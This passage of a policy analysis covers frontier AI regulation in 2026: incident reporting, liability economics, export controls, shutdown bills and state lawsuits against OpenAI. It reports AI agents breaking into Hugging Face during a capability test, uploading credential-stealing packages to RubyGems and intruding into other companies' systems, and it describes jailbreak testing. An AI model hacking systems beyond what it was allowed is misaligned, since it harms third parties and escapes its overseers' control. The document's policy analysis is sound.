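Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was unclear whether the hack had to be reported, and that arguably it did not. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, was more definite. He told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. That is an official's reading of the act, not a court's. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would have made no difference even if those laws had been in force, because a deadline applies only to an incident that meets the definition.

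### Why OpenAI told Europe

OpenAI did report the hack to the European AI Office, although the wording of the EU's definition was hardly a better fit. It covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, and the hack didn't damage any. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the problem arose because legislators wrote the definition for AI systems, then added rules for models after ChatGPT appeared without adapting the definition.

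The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, does the same. Neither document is binding, but the Commission enforces the rules for these models and has said it will apply its own interpretation of them.

The AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the more powerful model, so that model's involvement alone might not have triggered a report. GPT-5.6 Sol went on the market on July 9, while the incident was under way, which brought the case more clearly under the EU rules.

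Whether an incident was reported to European regulators therefore depended partly on whether OpenAI chose to interpret the rules broadly. In May 2026, other OpenAI agents had uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software registry, and some of them tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office.

### How the definitions may change

The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require developers to report a list of observable events, whether or not anyone is harmed. The list includes the theft of unreleased weights, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, and a model circumventing its developer's controls. The Hugging Face hack would qualify under at least two of these, so OpenAI would have had to report it without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The institute would also extend reporting to near misses and to all of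 a frontier developer's foundation models, regardless of training compute.

Wider reporting would cost companies more and could overwhelm a small state office with reports of minor events. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring rapid reports only for the most severe incidents and letting companies report many others periodically. They also warn against limiting the reporting duty to what companies find in risk assessments. If a company must disclose those findings but isn't required to assess its risks, it has a reason to avoid doing assessments.

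Politicians have moved in the same direction. In November the Governor of California published recommendations that include broader incident reporting. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has asked for a tougher version, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised draft of the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor by itself, as a category of catastrophic risk.

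In December Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters story, reports that the bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. The disclosure requirement matters more for a case like Hugging Face, where nobody was injured and neither threshold would have been met. The lower threshold would matter more for the man in the invented case, though whether frontier law covered his death would still depend on how much of the list of causes remained.

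### Shavell's four factors

Companies often answer for harm only after it happens, when the injured person sues. The prospect of having to pay gives them a reason to take precautions. "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, covers dangerous activities in general and identifies four factors that determine whether this kind of liability or rules set in advance by the state will work better.

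One factor is whether the company or the regulator understands the risks better. If the company does, it is better to make it pay for harm and let it choose the precautions. This favours liability for frontier AI, since the labs know far more about their models than any state office. SB 53 is partly a response to this gap in knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues describe its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

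Another factor is the company's ability to pay. A company can't lose more than it has, so it has little financial reason to worry about the difference between a disaster just large enough to bankrupt it and one ten times as large. This is the main economic argument for early rules on frontier models.

Liability also fails if the company is likely to escape a lawsuit. Victims may not know who harmed them, or the harm may appear years later. If a terrorist group released a pathogen, investigators might never learn which model had helped, and the developer would blame the terrorists. Consumer law has a similar problem because few people will sue over $100, which is one reason the FTC and state attorneys general bring cases on behalf of thousands of customers.

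Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only when someone has been hurt, while a regulator has to check careful companies as well as careless ones. Checking every firm that puts a chatbot on its website would be very expensive. Cost is much less of an objection to checking frontier models, because only a few companies train them.

Shavell favoured using both regulation and liability where neither works perfectly, and he argued that a company that obeys the rules should not automatically escape liability. SB 53 is consistent with this, since its duties add to those under other law.

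### A precaution that the firm won't buy

An example shows how much a firm's ability to pay for harm can matter. A hypothetical firm worth $50 billion has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The firm could halve that chance by spending $200 million on a precaution.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
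| Expected loss to the firm, which can pay at most $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The precaution gives society $500 million in expected benefit for $200 million, so it is worth buying. But the firm would spend $200 million to save itself $25 million, so if it cares only about money, it won't buy the precaution, even if a court would certainly hold it liable for all the harm.

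By contrast, if the same $50 billion firm owned the app that overcharged its subscribers, it could repay the $1 million many times over. As long as someone brings a case, the firm bears the full cost of the overcharging, so the state doesn't need to inspect its checkout page in advance.

The firm in the example is small by current standards. Hashim and colleagues report that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, which is more than the imagined harm. A company that could pay $1 trillion would save $500 million by taking the precaution, so it would take it without regulation. It would do so even if it expected to pay only $400 billion.

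That weakens the argument as applied to the richest developers, but probably not by much. A company's market valuation mostly reflects expected future profits, which would largely disappear if it caused one of the worst disasters in history. Victims could collect only from what was left. The company also has less reason to take the precaution if it might escape liability. If victims had only an even chance of winning, it would need to have $800 billion available before the precaution paid for itself.

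The example also supports a stronger law than SB 53. A rule requiring the precaution would work only if the expected penalty for ignoring the rule were more than $175 million, the firm's net cost of complying. SB 53 requires no particular precaution, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. It mainly adds information, which could help a legislature decide whether to require precautions later.

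### Guesswork, incumbents and early consumer rules

The 1-in-1,000 figure is made up, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a real one, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. The $200 million precaution is worth its cost only if the original chance of disaster is above 1 in 2,500. At 1 in 10,000, it would prevent $50 million in expected harm, so a rule requiring it would waste money.

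This is a good reason to be careful about expensive mandates, but a weaker argument against reporting duties, which cost little and produce some of the missing evidence. Ziosi and colleagues call the choice an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early can lock in bad policies and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. They regard SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before the larger decisions are made. But if the act doesn't require a report of something like the Hugging Face hack, it produces much less evidence than its supporters hoped.

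Some evidence also appears before any harm occurs. Less than a month after disclosing its part in the hack, OpenAI said that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on the model, according to Fortune (2026). This shows that a developer can find a dangerous capability early enough to act on it, although it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

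Critics also worry that early rules protect companies that are already ahead. Lawyers, evaluators and security staff cost a start-up a larger share of its budget than they cost OpenAI, and an established company may welcome rules that its future rivals can't afford. OpenAI's support for a tougher SB 53 is consistent with that suspicion, but one would also expect it from a company that had just lost control of its models. The current act limits the problem by placing most duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

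Some consumer rules also apply before any harm occurs. SB 243 requires a self-harm protocol before a chatbot may talk to anyone, and Adam's Law will require a risk assessment before some products reach children. The difference in timing is therefore one of degree, and Shavell's factors help explain the exceptions. A start-up with $2 million in the bank may be unable to pay damages for one child's death, just as a large lab may be unable to pay damages for a pandemic. Parents may also never learn what a chatbot said in private, which makes a lawsuit less likely.

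These early consumer duties still depend on someone offering a product to the public. The more powerful model in the Hugging Face hack had no subscribers, no advertisements and no planned release date, so a chatbot law would not have applied to it before the break-in, and might never have. SB 53 at least required OpenAI to have a plan for managing catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models.

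## Which governance tools exist only for frontier models?

Frontier governance shares many of its tools with other fields of law. A governance tool is a legal or administrative way to change what developers do, such as a duty to hire an auditor or a power to stop a release. One can identify the tools specific to frontier models by asking whether each would make sense for a consumer product with no dangerous capability.

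For an ordinary product like the tutoring app, an outside audit of how it treats children and a duty to report injuries would make sense. Nobody would propose that the National Security Agency (NSA) assess the app before its release, or that the company's foreign employees need an export licence to use it. In June 2026 the federal government set up voluntary NSA assessments for frontier models, and for a little over two weeks it required export licences for foreign employees to use two of them.

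| Tool | Sensible for an ordinary consumer product? | Closest counterpart | US status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yes | Audits of company accounts | Law in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Yes | Reports of hazardous defects in products | Law in California, and in New York and Illinois from 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Protection for employees who report financial fraud | Law in California, and in Illinois from 2027 |
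| Published policies | Yes | Privacy policies | Law in California, and in New York from 2027 and Illinois from 2028 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No | Safety trials of drugs | California developers must explain their approach, but the law prescribes no test |
| Security of model weights | No | Security at weapons laboratories | Same as for capability tests |
| Duties for models used only inside the company | No | Safety rules for laboratories that handle pathogens | Law in California |
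| Government testing before release | No | Drug approval | Voluntary |
| Limits on who may use a model | No | Arms export controls | Imposed on two models in June 2026, then withdrawn |
| Controls on chips and cloud computing | No | Export controls on other military technology | Law for chips, mostly proposed for the cloud |
| Power to stop a release or shut a model down | Partly | Product recalls | Proposed |

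Audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and published policies all have close counterparts in other areas of law. A manufacturer that learns of a hazardous defect must report it to the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission. Companies that sell shares to the public must hire outside auditors, and federal law protects their employees if they report fraud. Colorado's automated decision law requires developers to document the limits of their technology. Frontier laws impose similar duties but use a new trigger, the amount of compute used to train a model.

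The other tools also have counterparts, but mostly in the regulation of drugs, pathogens and weapons. They are specific to frontier models only in that they apply to no other AI products.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability test measures what a model could help a hostile person do, or what it could do by itself. Adam's Law also requires a risk assessment before release, but that assessment covers how a chatbot might harm a child who uses it.

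In a cyber test, evaluators might give the model software with a hidden flaw, along with the tools a human hacker would use, and see whether it can find the flaw and write a working attack. They often switch off the model's safeguards to learn what someone could achieve after getting round them. In a biology test, they might compare how far novices get with and without the model's help. The developer then checks the results against thresholds it set in advance and adds protections if the model has crossed one.

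Evaluators also attack a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups helped the company test the safeguards on Fable 5, a model it launched in June, for thousands of hours in total. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. Anthropic expected narrower jailbreaks to exist and doubted that any developer could currently prevent them all.

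SB 53 leaves the choice of tests and thresholds to developers but makes outside testing a little easier. Under the text AGORA reproduces, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so testers can start work before the developer has to publish a transparency report.

California Governor Newsom has since signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026), an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. These assessments would go beyond an Illinois audit, which checks whether a company followed its own rules.

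The July attack on Hugging Face happened during a capability test, but it is a stronger argument for isolating models properly than for testing them less. Without the test, the attack would not have taken place. OpenAI would still have built models with the same hacking skills, though, and it might have learned about those skills from a customer or a victim. SB 53 sets no standard for isolation and leaves developers to decide how to manage the risks of internal use.

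### Security of model weights

A thief who runs a model from stolen weights escapes the developer's monitoring, doesn't need an account that the developer could close, and can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Consumer law also has rules on data security, but they protect customers' records. If thieves copied the tutoring company's code, the company might lose money, but pupils would be no worse off. Thieves who copied a model that could break into a power grid's control systems might harm people who had never heard of the developer.

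Legislators agree on security measures more than on most other tools. CSIS found such measures in eight of the nine frontier frameworks it compared. The exception was Anthropic's proposal for legislators, and CSIS called the omission surprising.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized changes or transfers by outsiders or its own staff. The act doesn't prescribe a level of protection, such as the ability to withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

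The word "unreleased" probably covers any weights the company has not published, including those of a model it sells through an app, because customers can use the model without receiving its weights. On a narrower reading, the duty would end when the model went on sale, although theft of the weights would be just as dangerous afterward.

Legal security requirements may be needed even though the weights are among a developer's most valuable possessions and the developer already has strong reasons to guard them. The gap between private and public loss in Shavell's argument applies here too. A developer that considers only its own losses might pay for enough security to stop a competitor but decide that stopping a government is too expensive.

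Guarding one developer's weights achieves little if another publishes equally capable ones for anyone to download. In that case, security only delays wide access to those capabilities. The delay may still be valuable if software companies use it to repair the flaws that attackers would have used a stolen model to exploit.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer can use a model for months before any customer sees it, for example to write software or help train a successor. Consumer law barely applies during that time.

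SB 53 covers this period in three ways. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively internally. It must also explain there how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it. Finally, it must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal-use assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

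The developer must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this last duty is weak because the act doesn't set how often the developer must assess that risk. A company that promises monthly assessments in its framework would have to do them, but one that promises to assess the risk "when appropriate" might have very little to send.

The act also doesn't make clear what the office should do with a summary. The office has no power under the act to order changes, and only its employees with a specific need to know may see the summary. It can pass reports of critical safety incidents to the governor, the Legislature and the federal government, but the provision allowing this doesn't mention internal-use summaries.

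Even so, the attorney general could use a summary as evidence of a misleading statement if a developer told the state that a risk was negligible while its own tests suggested otherwise. The need for some outside view became clearer last summer. Forlini (2026) reports in the Fortune article *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack, Anthropic confirmed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems three times.

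Congress may follow the states in requiring large developers to report confidentially on catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from two House members, includes this requirement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws.

### Government testing before release

The Trump administration opposed most AI regulation until Anthropic released its Mythos model in restricted form in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered a compulsory review. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The administration settled on several voluntary arrangements for developers.

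The oldest of these tools are developers' agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release and do related research. CAISI sets standards and runs tests but doesn't license models, so a developer can still release a model that gets a bad result.

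President Trump signed an executive order on June 2. As printed in the Federal Register, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives federal agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

- Agencies develop classified benchmarks for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
- The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
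- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order requires a good deal of work from federal agencies but nothing from developers. "Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a company that offered two days would be within its terms. The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, although Forlini and others describe them as the period before public release. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

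The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was poor at hacking, would not be a covered frontier model. This is a large omission for a policy on dangerous capabilities, though CAISI's agreements let it test for other dangers.

The obvious weakness of voluntary testing is that the most reckless developer can refuse it. In practice, the leading companies have mostly cooperated. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a cyber model that month, as Forlini reports. A company may also doubt how voluntary the arrangement is. The law firm alert *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points out that a later government could use the institutions it creates for a compulsory scheme. Ten days after the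 order, the Commerce Department acted against a model it was worried about.

### Rules that nobody outside can read

The order's 60-day period ended on August 1. Three days later, the White House showed a draft of the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On the same day, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards for judging a model's risk to national security. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes those standards as opaque and the government's oversight as unpredictable.

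There are fair reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. Attackers would learn from a published test which hacking skills the government considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to perform well on it. But the government could still publish who reviews a model, how long the review takes and what happens if the reviewers are alarmed, because none of this would reveal the test questions. A start-up that wasn't at the meeting has no public document describing what to expect.

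Without a published text, outsiders also can't tell what the government promises the developers that take part, or whether it keeps its promises.

### The accord of September 29

On September 29, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They also said they would work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign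 voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson described it more exactly as a statement of principles with voluntary commitments, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

A signed public promise may still have some legal effect. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat the statement as deceptive, provided it mattered to those customers. In California, a false statement about managing catastrophic risk could also violate SB 53. As with safety frameworks, a specific promise, such as one to hire an auditor, would be easier to enforce than a vague one.

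Critics objected to relying on self-policing. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The companies had also already taken or promised some of the measures. Supporters can point to the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. That would give Congress a list the industry has already accepted, though a short one, since the accord doesn't require tests for particular capabilities or give the government access to models.

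Trump said about ten people might oversee the arrangement. In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Appointing officials to oversee voluntary promises does not by itself make them binding.

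### The export directive of June 12

The Commerce Department used a much stronger tool on June 12, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 or to give any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

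At 5:21 in the afternoon, Anthropic received the letter restricting foreign users. It could not separate them from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide, shutting down a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

The letter didn't explain the national security concern in any detail. According to public reporting that Mayer Brown summarizes, another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and reach the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic understood the evidence to be a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

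On June 26, Commerce allowed selected organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained under the original restriction. According to a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On June 30, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "a license is no longer required" for either, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

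Commerce relied on two powers. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered the use of both powers novel. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website.

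The law firm also points to a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill is weak evidence that Commerce lacks that power now, since legislators sometimes propose bills merely to remove doubt. Three opinions from the department itself are stronger evidence. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The withdrawal left that question open.

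The directive also seems inconsistent with the order Trump had signed ten days earlier. The order's section on frontier models says that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing requirement. This didn't stop Commerce from finding a licensing power in a different law, but a developer reading the order on June 3 could easily have concluded that the government would not require licenses.

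The most important objection concerns process. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports Representative Lori Trahan's complaint that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model", with no law or oversight. Members of Congress also wrote to Lutnick about what the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, calls a significant new application of these powers. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

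The government's best argument is that it needed to act quickly. If a jailbreak really had exposed a tool for attacking hospitals or banks, a six-week hearing would have come too late. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But a law granting emergency power can still require officials to write down their evidence and review the order within a few days. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

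### Chips and cloud computing

A government can also restrict the equipment that developers need. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and both the Biden and Trump administrations have changed the terms. These rules are law, but they affect models only indirectly, by making it harder for certain countries to train or run them.

Cloud access is the main gap in chip export controls. A company that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent time on the same chips in a data centre abroad, and under the Commerce Department's older opinions, such remote use didn't normally count as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended export controls to model weights, according to Mayer Brown, but the Trump administration has said it won't enforce that rule.

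President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report to the government when they trained very large models or acquired very large computing clusters. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have put duties on suppliers of computing power, but the state's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers.

Controlling computer chips is an attractive way to govern frontier models because chips are physical objects, few companies make the best ones, and large data centres are hard to hide. These controls can also work before there is a dangerous model to test. Governments have no reason to count chips when they regulate ordinary consumer products.

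Better training methods weaken chip controls, as they weaken compute thresholds, because a restriction that once would have stopped a developer may now only slow it down. Restrictions also give the affected countries a reason to build their own chip industries. Supporters can reply that a delay is useful when defenders need time, and that a developer with more chips can still run more experiments and serve more users, whatever its methods. If both sides are right, chip controls are better at preserving a lead than at preventing a disaster.

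### Shutting a model down

Product safety officials have a version of this power under consumer law, and can force a company to recall a dangerous toaster. A recall usually follows evidence that a product is defective, whereas frontier proposals would let officials act on what a model might do. Some would also cover models that nobody has sold.

Of the proposals to require a shutdown capability, SB 1047 came closest to becoming law. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy or modified version under its control. It would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. CSIS calls the provision one of the bill's most controversial and notes that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included it.

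Developers of open models had the strongest reason to object to the shutdown requirement, because they cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. The final bill partly addressed this objection by covering only copies the developer still controlled. That made compliance possible, but it left out stolen and published copies, which may be the most dangerous.

The idea returned in July, after the Hugging Face hack, when House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would go beyond SB 1047's shutdown rule by also letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to act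 against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The June directive gives some idea of the harm a mistaken shutdown can do. Customers lost Fable for 18 days because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered trivial. If hospitals or utilities come to depend on a model, switching it off could endanger people. A law could reduce that danger by letting officials order a slowdown or suspend one risky feature before resorting to a full shutdown. The Lieu and Moran bill at least allows a slowdown.

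### The bill the Senate didn't pass

In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (US Senate, 2026), which would make federal access compulsory instead. Developers would have to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market, or pay at least $100,000 for each day it remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill identifies frontier models by their capabilities rather than a fixed compute threshold.

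The NSA would test the model and share guidance, which the developer could ignore. It could not refuse permission. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by another law firm, King & Spalding, describes this as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

Handing over the weights is the riskiest part. It would give one agency copies of every covered American model, making that agency an obvious target for foreign spies. The NSA has long experience of guarding secrets, but it has also lost some, including hacking tools that criminals later used. Testing inside the developer's own data centre would avoid the extra copy, but officials would have to trust that the developer was showing them the real model.

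Warner's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, proposed an AI Safety Board with 45-day access to frontier models. On September 29, the day of the White House accord, he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Republican Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). His objection blocked only that request, and Warner promised to keep pushing the bill.

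Developers would probably object most to the delay, since some in the industry had wanted the June order to allow no more than 14 days. A 45-day wait would lose them sales and give rivals time to catch up. It would hurt them less if officials could test while the developer finished its own checks, and if every competitor faced the same wait. Officials would also need a way to act on what they found, because the power to inspect would not be enough to keep a model they judged dangerous off the market.

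## When do both bodies of law reach the same product?

Consumer law and frontier law can both apply when a frontier developer sells its own model to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. By late November 2026, at least eleven states had sued OpenAI, mainly under consumer protection statutes and older doctrines such as public nuisance.

### Florida's ten counts

Florida sued first, on June 1, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. It relies on almost every theory that consumer law offers:

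| Counts | Legal theory | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Unfair and unconscionable practices | OpenAI offered a dangerous product without adequate age checks, warnings or safety tests |
| 3 | Deception | It falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, reliable and adequately tested |
| 4 | Unfair practice, based on the federal children's privacy law | It collected data from children under 13 without telling parents or getting their consent |
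| 5 and 6 | Negligence and gross negligence | It took too little care in designing and testing ChatGPT and in warning users |
| 7 and 8 | Product liability | The design was defective, and users had no warning about self-harm, violence or addiction |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Consumers relied on false assurances that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| 10 | Public nuisance | OpenAI endangered public health throughout the state |

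Florida is seeking damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation, and permanent court orders against these practices. Willful violations include those in which the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13. If a court counted each of 20,000 children as one willful violation, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

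Some of Florida's allegations concern the same tests that frontier law covers. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports the state's claim that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only one week and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks before a release, allegedly admitted later that the process had been "squeezed". Florida uses this to argue that OpenAI misled ordinary users about testing.

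The state also cites Altman's warnings about human extinction as evidence that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits. This is probably the weakest part of the product liability claim, since the risk of extinction has not yet injured anyone. The deaths the complaint describes are much better evidence of a defect.

The defendants moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September. The children's privacy count relies on a federal statute, but that did not give the federal court jurisdiction over a state consumer claim, the judge held, according to *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), from Mealey's. The ruling settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides the children's privacy count.

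On September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction that went well beyond its June complaint. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. The motion cites the Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. The complaint included none of these, and the Hugging Face attack happened after it was filed. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*, say the request could further test how far states can restrict AI companies.

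### Eight suits on one day

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states coordinated the suits and share outside lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints. All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, according to the Platformer newsletter's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

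The states mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and simulated emotion to keep people talking, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. As evidence of deception, they cite a promise to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say OpenAI never kept.

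Like Florida's motion, the suits concern agents that break into other companies' systems. Iowa's suit includes a separate count on how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

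OpenAI replied that it already has "industry-leading" protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also wants rules that apply to the whole AI industry, not just one company. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, teenagers use ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. We can infer little from the average time about the users in these cases, because a small number of teenagers could spend hours a day on ChatGPT without changing the average much.

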